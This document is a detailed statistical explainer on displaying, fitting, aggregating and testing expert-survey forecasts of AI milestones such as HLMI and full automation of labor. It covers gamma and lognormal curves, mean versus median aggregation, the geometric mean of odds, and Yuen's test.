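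The choice of ranges can also create false patterns when people round. Most of the ranges in the table contain two multiples of ten, but 81–99% contains only one, 90%. If every respondent rounded to the nearest ten, the bar for that range would tend to be short for this reason alone. Ranges centred on multiples of ten, such as 85–94%, would avoid this, though the ranges next to 0% and 100% would still need care.

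### Cumulative plots and dot plots

A cumulative plot of the answers needs no ranges. For each value on the percentage scale, it shows what share of respondents gave that answer or a lower one. (The cumulative curve of a forecast has years along the bottom instead, so a caption should make clear which of the two it is.)

For panel A, the line reaches 30% of respondents at an answer of 20%, climbs steadily to 70% at an answer of 90%, and then jumps 30 points to 100% because 30% of respondents answered 100%. For panel B, the line reaches 50% at an answer of 20%, then stays flat until the end of the scale, where it jumps 50 points. Pile-ups of answers appear as vertical jumps, and gaps between clusters appear as flat stretches. Readers can still find the quartiles where the line crosses 25%, 50% and 75%.

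With this display, readers can tell 26% from 49% at a glance, which they can't do with a box plot. It also works well for dates, because the analyst doesn't have to turn "never" into a number. If 3% of respondents answer "never", the line levels off at 97%. However, many people find a histogram easier to read, because a cluster looks like a hill in a histogram and like a steep stretch of line here.

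A dot plot shows one dot per respondent and stacks identical answers. It is ideal for 20 people. For the retail question in 2073, the stack at 100% would be at least about 100 dots high, while some other answers would have one or two dots. At that size the dots merge, and the stack becomes a bar in a histogram with very narrow ranges.

Violin plots, which Potter lists among the variants of the box plot, replace the box with a smooth outline that is wide where answers are common. They would show panel B's two clusters. But smoothing spreads each answer over nearby values, so ten answers of exactly 100% become a bulge that extends down towards 90% and, unless the software cuts it off, beyond 100%. A reader couldn't tell whether those ten people all answered 100% or gave answers anywhere between 93% and 100%.

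### Letter-value plots

Hofmann and colleagues developed the letter-value plot for large data sets, where an ordinary box plot marks many outliers and shows little detail in the tails. Around the usual box, which holds the middle half of the data, it draws a narrower box that holds the middle three quarters, then one that holds the middle seven eighths, and so on, halving the share left outside each time. It stops when the tail has too few answers to estimate the next box reliably. Hofmann and colleagues prefer to stop when the 95% confidence interval for a box's edge would overlap the edge of the next box.

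For about 390 answers, this rule gives five nested boxes and leaves around six answers at each end as separate dots. For FAOL dates, this is clearly better than Tukey's rule on the ordinary scale, which would mark about 33 late answers. The extra boxes show how far the late tail extends, and the remaining dots, including the "never" answers, are the ones worth checking individually.

The letter-value plot helps much less when many probabilities are at the limit. If more than a quarter of the answers are 100%, all five boxes end there. The plot could show whether 5% or 10% of the answers are at 100%, because its additional boxes depend on percentiles farther out than the quartiles. It can't show whether the share is 26% or 49%, because it draws no percentiles between the 50th and the 75th. Twenty answers are only enough for the first box, so the two panels' letter-value plots are identical,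 just as their ordinary box plots are.

### Adjusting the whiskers for skew

Hubert and Vandervieren instead keep the box and change the limits according to how skewed the data are. They measure skewness with the medcouple (MC). They pair each answer below the median with each answer above it. For each pair, they take the upper answer's distance from the median minus the lower answer's, and divide the result by the distance between the two answers. The medcouple is the median of these values. It lies between −1 and 1, and is positive for a right skew and negative for a left skew.

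Verardi and Vermandele (2016), in *Outlier identification for skewed and/or heavy-tailed unimodal multivariate distributions*, give the resulting limits, where IQR is the interquartile range and Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles:

| | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| MC zero or positive | Q1 − 1.5 × e^(−4MC) × IQR | Q3 + 1.5 × e^(3MC) × IQR |
| MC negative | Q1 − 1.5 × e^(−3MC) × IQR | Q3 + 1.5 × e^(4MC) × IQR |

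When the medcouple is zero, the adjusted box plot has the same limits as Tukey's. For the HLMI dates in the lognormal model, the medcouple is about 0.38, which raises the upper limit from 79 years to about 167 and reduces the share of answers marked as too late from 7% to just over 1%. A logarithmic scale does slightly better, but the adjusted plot keeps the axis in ordinary years.

With the adjustment, the doubters about retail sales would also no longer count as outliers. If the box runs from 73% to 100%, a medcouple of −0.2 or lower puts the lower limit below 0%, so even an answer of 1% falls within the limits.

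The adjusted box plot still hides the size of the pile-up, however. Its upper whisker has to end at an actual answer, and when the top of the box is at 100%, no answer can be higher. The adjustment doesn't change the box or the median line, so the plot looks the same whether 26% or 49% of answers are at 100%. Panels A and B have medcouples of −0.06 and 0, and their adjusted plots are identical too.

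Verardi and Vermandele point out that Hubert and Vandervieren chose their formulas by simulating distributions with medcouples below 0.6, so when the skew is more severe, the share of answers marked as outliers may be far from 0.7%. They add that the adjusted plot performs poorly on skewed data with fixed limits, and a percentage scale has limits at 0% and 100%. When there is only room for a box plot, printing the shares of 0% and 100% answers at its two ends restores more of the missing information than any change to the whiskers.

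## How are the answers turned into one curve for the whole group?

ESPAI's analysts calculate published dates, such as 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in two steps. They fit a cumulative curve to each respondent's three points, then combine the curves into one. The fitting badly distorts some people's forecasts but hardly affects the group result. Combining the curves differently can move a date by decades or even centuries.

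Adamczewski, in his analysis for AI Impacts, gives two reasons for fitting a curve to each answer. Half the respondents gave years and half gave probabilities, and these can only be combined once each answer is a complete curve. Comparing waves also requires values between the points, because "within 20 years" meant 2036 in the first wave and 2043 in the third. For a single question in a single form, an analyst could skip the fitting and report the raw answers.

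Cumulative probabilities can't decrease over time, so researchers have to remove answers that do before fitting a curve. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed such answers from 196 participants.

### The gamma curve

ESPAI uses the gamma curve, which has two adjustable numbers: a shape k and a scale θ (theta), measured in years. To find the probability that the milestone arrives within t years, draw the graph of x^(k−1) × e^(−x) for positive x. The probability is the share of the area under the graph that lies to the left of t/θ:

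F(t) = (area from 0 to t/θ) / (total area)

Doubling θ doubles every date on the curve, so it leaves the ratios between dates unchanged. Those ratios depend only on k.

| Shape k | 50% date divided by 10% date | 90% date divided by 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 7.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

This is why a gamma curve can generally match two points but not three. The 10% and 50% dates determine k and θ, which then determine the 90% date. The invented respondent at the start, who answered 5, 20 and 60 years, has a first ratio of 4. That gives a k of about 1.5 and a 90% date of 53 years instead of 60. The error is small, since the curve gives 93% at 60 years.

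It is much larger for someone who answers 30, 50 and 150 years. Her first ratio is 1.7, so a gamma curve through her first two points reaches 90% after about 77 years. By 150 years, her own answer for 90%, the curve is at 99.99%.

### Squared error and log loss

When no curve passes through all three points, the analyst needs a rule for choosing the least bad one. ESPAI uses least squares. If p is the probability at one of the respondent's points and q is the curve's value there, the rule minimises the sum of (p − q)² over the three points. The main alternative is the log loss, which minimises the sum of

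−[ p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q) ]

The table shows approximately what each rule does with answers of 30, 50 and 150 years. The last row gives the log loss above that of a perfect fit.

| | Her answer | Least-squares fit | Log-loss fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at 30 years | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Probability at 50 years | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Probability at 150 years | 90% | 99.99% | 93% |
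| Sum of squared errors | | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Excess log loss | | 0.57 | 0.06 |

Least squares fits the last point poorly because the penalty for overshooting it is so small. A curve can't exceed 100%, so overshooting a stated 90% adds at most 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error, while missing the 50% point can add up to 0.25.

Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real answers. In the worst fits, the curve matched two points exactly and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. In the case mentioned earlier, the respondent gave a 90% chance at 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He estimates that more than 15% of the least-squares fits are extremely poor, though most are close to the log-loss fits.

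He therefore considers log loss the appropriate rule for this kind of data. His argument is convincing for a respondent who was asked for her 90% date and gave one, but less so for someone who typed 100. Log loss gives about the same penalty for fitting a stated 100% as 98% and for missing a stated 50% by ten points. If she was rounding from 98% anyway, the rule distorts the rest of her curve to match a number she didn't mean literally.

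### Fitting answers of 0% and 100%

No gamma curve reaches 100% at any finite date, because the graph of x^(k−1) × e^(−x) stays above zero however large x becomes, so some area always remains to the right. A single answer of 100% causes little trouble, since a curve at 99.9% is close enough. Three identical answers of 0% or 100% cause more trouble.

Suppose someone answers 100% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 1 and θ = 1 year reaches 99.995% at 10 years, so it fits almost perfectly, and its 50% date is about eight months away. Reducing θ to one month improves the fit and moves the 50% date to three weeks away. Every further reduction in θ lowers the error slightly, so there is no best fit, and the result depends on when the software stops searching. This has little effect on the group curve, because all these curves are near 100% from year 10 onwards.

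Answers of 0%, 0% and 0% are more troublesome because very different curves fit them almost equally well. With k = 10, a curve with its 50% date at 200 years is at only 0.02% after 50 years, and a curve with the same shape and a 50% date at 2,000 years is a nearly identical fit. By 2843, however, the first curve is at almost 100% and the second is below 1%.

At least 15% of respondents asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) in the fixed-years form gave it a 0% chance of happening within 50 years, and therefore within 10 and 20 years too. They make up about 7.5% of the sample when the two forms have equal weight. Choosing between equally good fits for these people alone could move the average curve in 2843 by about seven percentage points.

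A small change in an answer can also move the fitted curve in the wrong direction. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 years matches the median FAOL answers of 0%, 2% and 10%, and reaches 50% after 158 years. (The lognormal curve in the table on cure models matched the same answers and reached 50% after 229.) If a respondent with these answers rounds her 2% down to 0%, her answers become more sceptical, but her fitted curve moves earlier. A steeper curve now fits better because it can stay nearer zero at 20 years and still pass through 10% at 50. With k = 10, it reaches 50% after 78 years. Raising k further always improves the fit slightly, and in the limit the curve jumps from 0% to 100% at 50 years.

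### Curves that match all three points

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with what he calls flexible distributions, which interpolate a smooth curve through all three of a respondent's points. The algorithm is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so others can check the results.

The group curve barely changed, even when he kept the gamma family and switched to log loss, or tried other standard families such as the Weibull. In his summary for AI Impacts, he rates his confidence in the new curves as "high" and their numerical impact as "minimal". He suggests that the acceptable fits outnumber the bad ones, but says he still doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

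Part of the explanation may be that a huge error in odds can be a modest one in percentage points. For the respondent who answered 30, 50 and 150 years, the gamma curve is at 90% after 77 years, while a straight line between her last two points is at 61%. If 15% of the sample had an error of 29 points, all in the same year and the same direction, the average would move by about 4 points. In practice the errors fall in different years, and some cancel out.

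Exact curves don't solve the problem of open-ended answers, because a curve that passes through 0%, 0% and 0% can still take any shape after 50 years.

### Three ways to combine probabilities

Write F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on up to Fₙ(t) for the n respondents' probabilities that the milestone arrives within t years. Mean aggregation, which ESPAI has used from the start, averages them:

mean = [ F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t) ] / n

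Median aggregation sorts the same n probabilities and takes the middle one. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p to odds, o = p/(1 − p). It then multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts back:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

probability = G / (1 + G)

Here are the results for some invented groups of three:

| Probabilities | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
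|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 30%, 80% | 37.0% | 30% | 20.6% |
| 0.1%, 30%, 80% | 36.7% | 30% | 10.7% |
| 0%, 30%, 80% | 36.7% | 30% | 0% |
| 1%, 30%, 100% | 43.7% | 30% | 100% |
| 0%, 30%, 100% | 43.3% | 30% | undefined |

The first two rows show the argument for using odds. Someone who says 0.1% instead of 1% has made a claim ten times stronger, yet the mean barely moves and the median doesn't move at all. The geometric mean of odds falls by half. Adamczewski finds this theoretically appealing but advises it only if we can take extreme predictions at face value. Some of the "sure things" predicted by Tetlock's experts didn't happen, which is a good reason not to take such predictions at face value.

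The last three rows show the effect of answers of 0% and 100%. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, and zero times any finite number is zero, so one such answer makes the result 0% if nobody has answered 100%. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, so one such answer makes the result 100% if nobody has answered 0%, even in a survey with more than a thousand respondents. When both are present, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined.

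The mean is affected far less. Suppose a quarter of respondents say 100% but mean something between 95% and 100%. Replacing all their answers with 95% would lower the mean by 1.25 points, the most it could fall. Zeros matter a little more when the mean is small, because the same change is proportionally larger. At least half of the answers about FAOL within ten years were 0%, and the mean was 6.0%. If every zero stood for 2%, the true mean would be at least 7.0%, or a sixth higher.

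Computer rounding can also distort very confident answers. Adamczewski notes that standard software can store 0.000000000000000001 accurately enough but rounds one minus that number to 1, so a very confident "yes" turns into certainty sooner than an equally confident "no". Storing the numbers differently would fix this, but many respondents typed 0% or 100% themselves, and those answers imply infinite odds against or for an event however they are stored.

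The method can work on other data. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson fitted gamma curves to a separate set of AGI forecasts and combined them by the geometric mean of odds. He got a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, which he called "pretty similar" to the original combined forecast. None of the curves can have been at exactly 0% or 100% in those years, because that would have made the result 0%, 100% or undefined.

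### Limiting the extremes

One way to rescue the geometric mean of odds is winsorizing, which replaces extreme values with less extreme ones. With limits of 1% and 99%, for example, every probability below 1% becomes 1% and every one above 99% becomes 99%. The calculation then always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the limits. For three people who say 20%, 30% and 100%:

| Limits | Geometric mean of odds |
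|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 50% |
| 1% and 99% | 69% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 83% |
| 0.01% and 99.99% | 91% |

The effect is smaller in a large group but doesn't disappear. If a quarter of respondents answer 100% and nobody is near 0%, each tenfold widening of the limits multiplies the group's odds by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. The respondents' answers don't determine where to set the limits, so Adamczewski rejects the method for headline results.

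He did use it to compare methods, and found that for both HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary mean of probabilities roughly matched the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. Taking the mean is therefore roughly like moving every answer beyond those limits back to the nearest limit. He considers this quite extreme, because respondents give dates at 10% and 90% on the fixed-probabilities form itself. It looks more reasonable given how often experts' near-certain forecasts turn out wrong.

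### Combining dates instead of probabilities

In all three methods, the analyst works vertically on a chart, choosing a year and combining the probabilities. The analyst can also work horizontally, choosing a probability and combining the dates at which the individual curves reach it.

The ordinary mean fails here as it did for the raw answers, because a few very late dates decide the result.

A geometric mean of years, which averages the logarithms, is much less sensitive to very large answers. Among the 875 dates for a 90% chance of HLMI, four answers of 100 million years would raise it by only about 7% compared with four answers at the median of 50 years. But 100 million is a placeholder for "never", and a true "never" would make the geometric mean infinite. An answer of zero years, meaning that machines can already do the task, would make it zero.

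The median has neither problem and gives the same curve in both directions. Adamczewski wrote that he believed this was a theorem but had not found or written a proof. The proof is short for an odd number of respondents.

Suppose there are 2m + 1 respondents, and each person's curve is continuous and always rising. For a given probability p, let T be the median of the dates at which the curves reach p.

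1. At least m + 1 people reach p at T or earlier. Their curves rise, so at T they give a probability of p or more.
2. At least m + 1 people reach p at T or later. At T they give a probability of p or less.
3. Sort the 2m + 1 probabilities at T. The middle one is at least p by step 1 and at most p by step 2, so it equals p.

For every probability p, the median date therefore lies on the curve made from the median probabilities, so the two curves are the same.

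With an even number of respondents, the usual median averages the two middle values, so the vertical and horizontal curves can differ. Suppose one person's probability rises in a straight line to 100% at 20 years and another's to 100% at 100 years. At 20 years their probabilities are 100% and 20%, which average 60%, so the vertical curve reaches 60% at 20 years. But the two people reach 60% at 12 and 60 years, which average 36, so the horizontal curve reaches 60% at 36 years. The curves match if the analyst always takes the lower of the two middle probabilities and the later of the two middle dates. In a large sample the two middle values are usually so close that the choice makes no difference, except where the answers form two clusters with a gap between them.

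Hora, Fransen and colleagues had proved a decade earlier, in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013), that taking medians of cumulative probabilities is equivalent "under certain conditions" to combining the dates. Some condition is necessary, as the even case shows. Flat stretches also cause trouble, because a curve that stays at 20% for a decade has no single 20% date.

### Why the mean curve rises so slowly

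Adamczewski compared mean and median aggregation for HLMI, FAOL and four occupations. In all six cases, the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it, because the answers are skewed right in early years and left in late ones.

The same crossing appears in the fitted curves from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. For researchers and the public together, the mean and median are almost equal for 2050, and by 2070 the median is eight points above the mean.

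The lognormal model gives exact formulas for both curves. With M for the group's median date, σ for personal doubt and s for disagreement between people, they are:

median curve = Φ( ln(t/M) / σ )

mean curve = Φ( ln(t/M) / √(σ² + s²) )

Both curves reach 50% at M. The median curve is as steep as a typical respondent's own curve, while the mean curve is flatter because it includes the disagreement. Using the rough values estimated earlier from the answers in years, the model gives these dates, in years ahead:

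| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean curve | 7 | 20 | 60 |
| HLMI, median curve | 9 | 20 | 43 |
| FAOL, mean curve | 26 | 70 | 187 |
| FAOL, median curve | 52 | 70 | 95 |

The actual mean curve for FAOL is slower still and reaches 80% only in 2843, 820 years after the survey, because respondents near 0% pull the mean down. If a quarter of respondents are at 0% in some year, the mean can't exceed 75% in that year, even if everyone else is certain. The mean can't reach 80% until the most sceptical respondents' curves start to rise, and for some of them that takes many centuries. In the fixed-probabilities form, at least 15% of respondents put their 90% date 500 or more years away. The median curve reaches 80% once half of the respondents do, however low the others are.

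So the year 2843 mostly reflects the answers of a sceptical minority and the curves the analysts fitted to them. It shouldn't be read as the date by which a typical researcher thinks full automation is 80% likely.

### Comparing the published curves

Adamczewski's analysis for AI Impacts sets his preferred curve beside the two earlier ones:

| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
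| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The paper on the 2023 wave puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2116, not 2110.)

The difference between the 50% dates in the first row (2047) and the last row (2073) can't be attributed to median aggregation alone, because the last row also merges the answers about HLMI with the later ones about FAOL.

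The table is enough to separate the two effects roughly. With equal weights, a merged mean curve would lie halfway between the HLMI and FAOL mean curves. In 2048 those curves are at about 50% and just under 20%, so the merged mean would be about 35%. In 2103 they are at just under 80% and 50%, which gives about 64%. A straight line between these two points puts the merged mean at about 48% in 2073.

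| Year | Merged mean curve (estimate) | Merged median curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 35% | 20% |
| 2073 | 48% | 50% |
| 2103 | 64% | 80% |

By this estimate, nearly all of the shift in the 50% date comes from merging the two questions. Median aggregation makes the curve much steeper but hardly moves its middle. This agrees with Adamczewski's remark that his methods give 50% dates very similar to the original ones when he keeps HLMI and FAOL separate.

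### Other surveys that used medians

*Forecasting Transformative AI* reports a survey from 2018 that applied median aggregation. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) received 164 complete responses from people attending three AI conferences. They asked when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks humans are paid to do, fitted gamma curves by least squares and took the median probability at each year. These are the results, in years, for a single broadly capable system that could do 99% of the tasks:

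| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the answers | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Mean of the answers | 58 | 106 | 219 |
| Median aggregate curve | 28 | 56 | 99 |

The aggregate curve stays close to the plain medians, as the proof suggests. The two would be equal if the fits were perfect and both rows covered the same respondents, so the six-year gap at 50% probably comes from the gamma fitting. The means are about twice as large, even though Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated every answer above 5,000 years as "never" and dropped it. Fifteen participants gave such an answer for this milestone. If all 15 count as later than any date, the median of all the answers is the 55th percentile of the remaining ones instead of the 50th.

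Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, took medians at a different stage. Their 2019 survey asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers, then defined the group's curve by the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter, calculated separately.

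They had planned to use the mean of probabilities but switched because they had evidence that the new method forecasts more accurately. They also found it simpler to compute and less sensitive to outliers. It produced a steeper curve than the mean, but the 50% year, 2060, was nearly the same. When they applied it to ESPAI's 2016 data, they got 2058 instead of the published 2061.

A weakness of this method is that the median shape and the median scale can come from different people. Suppose three respondents have shapes of 1, 2 and 5 and scales of 20, 40 and 5 years. Their 50% dates are 14, 67 and 23 years away, so the median is 23. But a curve with the median shape of 2 and the median scale of 20 reaches 50% at 34 years. Another limitation, which Zhang and colleagues point out, is that a gamma curve always approaches 100%, although some respondents may think the milestone will never arrive.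 They suspect this partly explains why their curve is so steep.

The simplest method is to take the median of the forecasters' own medians, which requires no curves. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* does this for its 2025 forecasting survey and reports a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This is the year when the median curve reaches 50%, but it doesn't show how unsure the forecasters were.

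### Mean or median?

The strongest evidence for the median comes from Hora and colleagues, who showed that it is better calibrated than the mean of probabilities when experts are independent and well calibrated. When those experts also report curves of the same basic form, the median gives a narrower forecast. The mean is too cautious in such cases because it adds the experts' disagreement to uncertainty each of them has already included.

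ESPAI's respondents probably don't meet those conditions. They read the same papers and see the same product launches, so their errors are likely to be related. They are probably not well calibrated either, at least for FAOL. By the rough estimate given earlier, at most about a third of their 10–90% periods can contain the true date, whereas 80% would if they were well calibrated. A median curve is about as confident as a typical respondent, so it would be overconfident too. In the lognormal model, the median curve's 10–90% period for FAOL runs from 44 to 111 years ahead, which is very narrow for a question on which experts differ by centuries.

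The median can hide disagreement among experts. In the panel of five, each expert was certain of a different date (2030, 2040, 2050, 2070 or 2100). Just before 2050, only two of them think the milestone has arrived, so the median probability is 0%. In 2050 a third expert joins them, and the median jumps to 100% even though all five disagree about the date. The mean rises by 20 points at each date, so it still shows how spread out their answers are.

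A median can also be unstable when opinion is split. If 51 people say 5% and 49 say 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 49%. If two people switch from 5% to 95%, the median becomes 95% and the mean 51%. The fitted FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 fall into two such clusters.

The mean can also be interpreted as the probability you would hold if you thought one respondent was right, had no idea which, and picked one at random. It is less reliable in the far tail, where a few people who answered 0% for every year, and the arbitrary curves fitted to their answers, can delay a date by centuries. They don't affect the median, so it is the better guide to what the middle respondent believes about late dates.

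Adamczewski calls the mean a reasonable option and says he chose the median only because it gives the same result for years and probabilities. Using the median is one of four changes he made to the earlier analysis. He rates its numerical impact as "high" and his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". The choice matters little for the 50% date, but for the 20% and 80% dates the mean is the safer forecast, because its wider range allows for the possibility that most of the experts are wrong.

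## How should such results be compared and reported?

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. Two samples of researchers would give slightly different dates even if opinion had not changed, so a comparison needs an estimate of how much they would differ by chance. The t-test is the usual tool, but with answers in years it fails for the same reason as the ordinary mean.

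### How a few answers of "never" decide a t-test

A t-test divides the difference between two groups' means by its standard error, an estimate of how much that difference would vary from sample to sample. Analysts usually call the result statistically significant if it is above about 2 or below about −2, because chance alone would produce a value that far from zero only about 5% of the time.

Suppose k of the n people in one group say "never", nobody in the other group does, and the analyst replaces the word with a huge number of years, X. The difference between the means is then about kX/n, and its standard error is about √k × X/n. Dividing one by the other gives

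t ≈ √k

Both X and n cancel out of t. Three answers of "never" give a t of 1.7 and four give 2.0, while the hundreds of people who named a date have almost no effect on it.

Comparing means can even show a change in the wrong direction. The survey team probably replaced "never" with a much larger number in 2023 than in 2022. If so, the ordinary means for full automation of labor (FAOL) would show the forecast moving later by hundreds of thousands of years, even though most respondents' forecasts had moved earlier.

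### Yuen's test

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means. The usual version drops the lowest 20% and the highest 20% of each group before averaging. If five people answer 8, 12, 20, 30 and 80 years, the trimmed mean is the average of 12, 20 and 30, which is 20.7. It stays the same if the last person answers "never" instead of 80.

The test statistic is

T = (difference between the trimmed means) / √(d₁ + d₂)

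where each group contributes

d = (n − 1) × s² / (h × (h − 1))

Here n is the number of answers, h is the number left after trimming, and s² is a variance. To calculate s², the analyst replaces each dropped answer with the nearest one that stayed, so the five answers become 12, 12, 20, 30 and 30. Using only the three that stayed would understate the spread of the group's answers.

Grace and colleagues ran a bootstrap version, which shifts both groups to the same trimmed mean, draws thousands of new samples from them with replacement, and calculates T for each. The p-value is the share of these T values that are at least as far from zero as the T from the original data.

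| 50% date, 2022 against 2023 | Drop in trimmed mean | T | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 years | 4.96 | .0001 |
| FAOL | 37.5 years | 2.84 | .0052 |

In their full list of tests, the p-value for HLMI is listed as 0. Every p-value on that list is a multiple of .0002, which suggests they used 5,000 resamples. The zero therefore probably means that none of the 5,000 produced a T as large as 4.96.

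Of the 39 comparisons in the list, 13 have a p-value below .05, while chance alone would produce about two. All 13 changes are towards earlier dates, so a general shift in opinion is hard to doubt, but some individual results could be flukes.

Holm's correction guards against false positives when many comparisons are made. It compares the smallest of m p-values with .05/m, the next smallest with .05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that fails. When the correction covers all 39 comparisons, only the HLMI change remains significant. The FAOL change is also significant if we count just the two headline questions, which seems fair, since the paper was written to explain those two changes.

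The test also compares the number of years until each milestone, not the calendar date. The surveys were about 14 months apart, so the number of years would have dropped by a little over one even if nobody had changed their mind about the date. This makes no difference for HLMI, where the drop was far larger. But for a robot that beats the fastest humans in a 5 km street race, the drop was 3.5 years, with an interval from 0.3 to 6.8. This is statistically significant (p = .0362) and still compatible with an unchanged date.

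Trimming has a drawback too, because the trimmed mean would hardly change if the share of people who say "never" doubled from 5% to 10%. These tests also cover only the half of the sample that answered in years, so they can't show whether the people who gave probabilities changed their minds as well.

### Regression on the logarithm of years

A regression can compare several groups at once. Zhang and colleagues used one to try to explain differences between the 50% dates in their 2019 survey by respondents' backgrounds and the form of the question. They took the logarithm of the number of years, which reduces the influence of very long forecasts and turns differences into ratios. They therefore assumed that a factor such as question form shortens everyone's forecast by the same percentage, whether the person expects to wait 10 years or 100.

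Their coefficient for the fixed-probabilities form was −0.570. Zhang and colleagues describe this as forecasts 57% shorter than in the fixed-years form, but a coefficient on a logarithmic scale has to be converted first:

1 − e^(−0.570) = 0.43

The forecasts were about 43% shorter. A coefficient can be read directly as a percentage when it is small (−0.05 means 4.9% shorter), but not when it is large. For researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia, the same misreading gives a difference of 49%, when the correct figure is just under 40%.

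The standard error of 0.195 gives a 95% interval from 17% to 61% shorter. The 2023 ESPAI result, 17 years against 34, is 50% shorter and falls inside that interval. Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their significant results would remain significant after Holm's correction, and they ask anyone who cites the results to mention this. The effect of question form is still believable because it also appeared in every ESPAI wave up to 2023.

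Their regression used robust standard errors, which allow some groups' answers to be more spread out than others'. Despite their name, these don't reduce the influence of extreme answers. Zero has no logarithm, so when taking logs the analyst has to drop or change any answer of zero years.

### Tests that use ranks or shuffled labels

A rank test can include answers of "never" without assigning them a number. The best known, the Mann–Whitney test, pairs each person in one group with each person in the other and counts how often the first group's answer is earlier, counting ties as half. Suppose one panel answers 5, 10, 15, 18 and 25 years and another answers 8, 12, 20, 30 and 80. The first panel's answer is earlier in 17 of the 25 pairs, or 68%. The result would be the same if the person who answered 80 years had said "never".

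If the two groups held the same range of opinions, the expected figure would be 50%. The test assumes that respondents answered independently and that "never" belongs after every date. It also works for probabilities, including 0% and 100%. Its result can't be converted into years without further assumptions. It can also miss a real difference, because the figure stays near 50% if one group is more divided than the other but has the same middle.

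Zhang and colleagues used another method to compare their 2019 respondents with those from 2016. In a randomization test, a computer shuffles the labels "2016" and "2019" among the respondents many times and checks how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. This assumes only that the labels would be interchangeable if opinion hadn't changed. The analyst still has to decide how to measure a difference between two curves, and they used two measures:

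- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curves in any year.
- The Wasserstein distance is the area between them.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the area between the curves can give different rankings of the same changes. A gap of 20 percentage points that lasts five years gives a statistic of 20 points and an area of one year, while a gap of 5 points that lasts 60 years gives a statistic of 5 points and an area of three years. For human-level machine intelligence, neither measure showed a significant change between the two surveys. For some of the narrower milestones, significance depended on the choice of measure.

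Forty-nine of the 2016 respondents were also asked the same question again, so any change in the group's answers can't be due to a difference in who took part. The group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant.

### Models for answers at 0% and 100%

Probabilities are easier to compare than years because no single answer can dominate the average. With 837 people in the fixed-years half of the HLMI sample, the standard error of the average can't be more than 1.7 percentage points, and a t-test on the averages works reasonably well. But the test doesn't show how the answers changed, since an average can rise because a few more people answer 100% or because everyone becomes slightly more confident.

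Beta regression is a common model for proportions. The beta distribution it uses can be shaped like a hump, a slope or a U between 0% and 100%. The standard model can't handle answers of exactly 0% or 100%, but two extensions of it can.

**Zero-one-inflated beta regression** has separate equations for the share of respondents who answer 0%, the share who answer 100%, and the average of everyone else. It assumes that answers of 0% and 100% come from a different process than the rest. This suits questions about a narrow task that some respondents think machines can already do, because those respondents answer 100% for a reason that doesn't apply to the others. For example, a product launch might double the number of 100% answers and leave the rest unchanged.

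**Ordered beta regression**, which the political scientist Robert Kubinec introduced, assumes one underlying scale of confidence with two cutpoints. People below the lower cutpoint answer 0%, people above the upper one answer 100%, and the rest give something in between. For a group with score η (eta) and cutpoints c₁ and c₂:

share at 0% = 1 − L(η − c₁)

share at 100% = L(η − c₂)

average of the other answers = L(η)

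where L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With cutpoints at −2 and 2, an increase of one point in the score has these effects:

| Score | Answer 0% | Answer 100% | Average of the rest | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 27% | 73% | 77% |

A single coefficient moves all of these figures together, so detecting a change takes less data. The model fits the view that most people who answer 100% are rounding up from the high nineties. It seems the better starting point for FAOL, because few people can think that milestone has already arrived. For the old narrow tasks, I expect the model with separate equations to fit better, and an analyst can fit both and compare.

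Each respondent gives three probabilities per milestone, and these are not independent. The analyst should therefore compare one time horizon at a time or use a model that allows for repeated answers from the same person.

### Two kinds of shaded band

The ESPAI charts show a 95% bootstrap band around the average curve. A computer draws 1,714 respondents at random from the 1,714 who answered, allowing repeats, and averages their curves. It repeats this thousands of times, and the band covers the middle 95% of the averages at each year. The band shows how much the average depends on which researchers happened to respond.

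With a sample this large, the band would be narrow however much respondents disagreed. Probabilities between 0% and 100% can't have a standard deviation above 50 points, so the band can extend at most about 2.4 points either side of the average, even if half the respondents say 0% and half say 100%. For the 461 people who answered in 2022, the limit is about 4.6 points. The band would therefore shrink by nearly half between the waves even if respondents disagreed just as much in both.

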